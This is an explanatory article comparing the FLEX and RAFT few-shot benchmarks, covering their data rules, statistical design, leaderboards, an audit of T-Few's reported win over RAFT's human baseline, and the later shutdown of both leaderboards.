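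The ban on validation labels is the most important rule the two benchmarks share. They differ on unlabelled data because Bragg and colleagues argue that collecting it can be expensive too, while Alex and colleagues reason that anyone with a classification task usually has plenty. Both positions are defensible, but the difference makes scores from the two benchmarks hard to compare.

FLEX handles uncertainty better. Bragg and colleagues simulated how to divide a fixed amount of computing between more tasks and more test items per task. They needed more than 60 tasks for a 95% interval to contain the true accuracy between 94% and 96% of the time, whereas several earlier evaluations had used one, five or ten. They settled on 90 tasks with about 470 test items each, and evaluating their own model took 48 hours on one graphics card. Every method gets the same tasks, so researchers can compare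 methods with paired tests. However, the tasks reuse examples from the same datasets, so the intervals are of little use for judging performance on new data.

To isolate what a model learned from other labelled tasks, FLEX also has two leaderboards, one for pretrained models with no further training on related tasks and one for models that also train on a fixed set of them. For Bragg and colleagues' own model, UniFew, this extra training raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 71.0% with no examples of the test task, and from 69.3% to 77.9% with a few.

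RAFT is closer to what a small team would face. Alex and colleagues chose 50 labelled examples per task because, in their experience, people will label about that many for a task with a few thousand items. One task sorts banking questions into 77 classes, so at least 27 classes have no labelled example. Competitors get the instructions written for human annotators and upload only their predictions. The organisers kept the test labels private and scored entries once a week, which limits how much anyone can learn by submitting repeatedly.

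Even so, RAFT results need auditing. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) introduced T-Few, the first model to beat RAFT's human baseline, by 75.8 to 73.5. The paper reports these figures as accuracy, but RAFT's metric is macro-F1. The human baseline comes from crowd workers without specialist knowledge, and GPT-3 had already beaten them on three of the 11 tasks. The paper also says that cheating by looking at the test labels is impossible. However, Alex and colleagues note that the labels for nine of the 11 test sets were publicly available elsewhere, though awkward to find. A model trained on web data since then could have seen them.

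Neither benchmark seems to still have a working public leaderboard. In June 2026, RAFT's page on the account of Ought, the non-profit behind the benchmark, showed a runtime error. The last change to Ought's *raft-leaderboard*, more than two years earlier, added a maintenance message. Ai2, the institute that hosted FLEX's leaderboards, announced that it would archive its leaderboard site in mid-May 2025 and accept no new submissions.

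Now that both leaderboards are gone, FLEX is easier to keep using than RAFT. Ai2's *FLEX* toolkit can generate the tasks and score predictions on a researcher's own computer. RAFT's examples can still be downloaded, but outsiders have no official way to score new predictions without the leaderboard, and may have no way at all for the two tasks whose test labels were never public.
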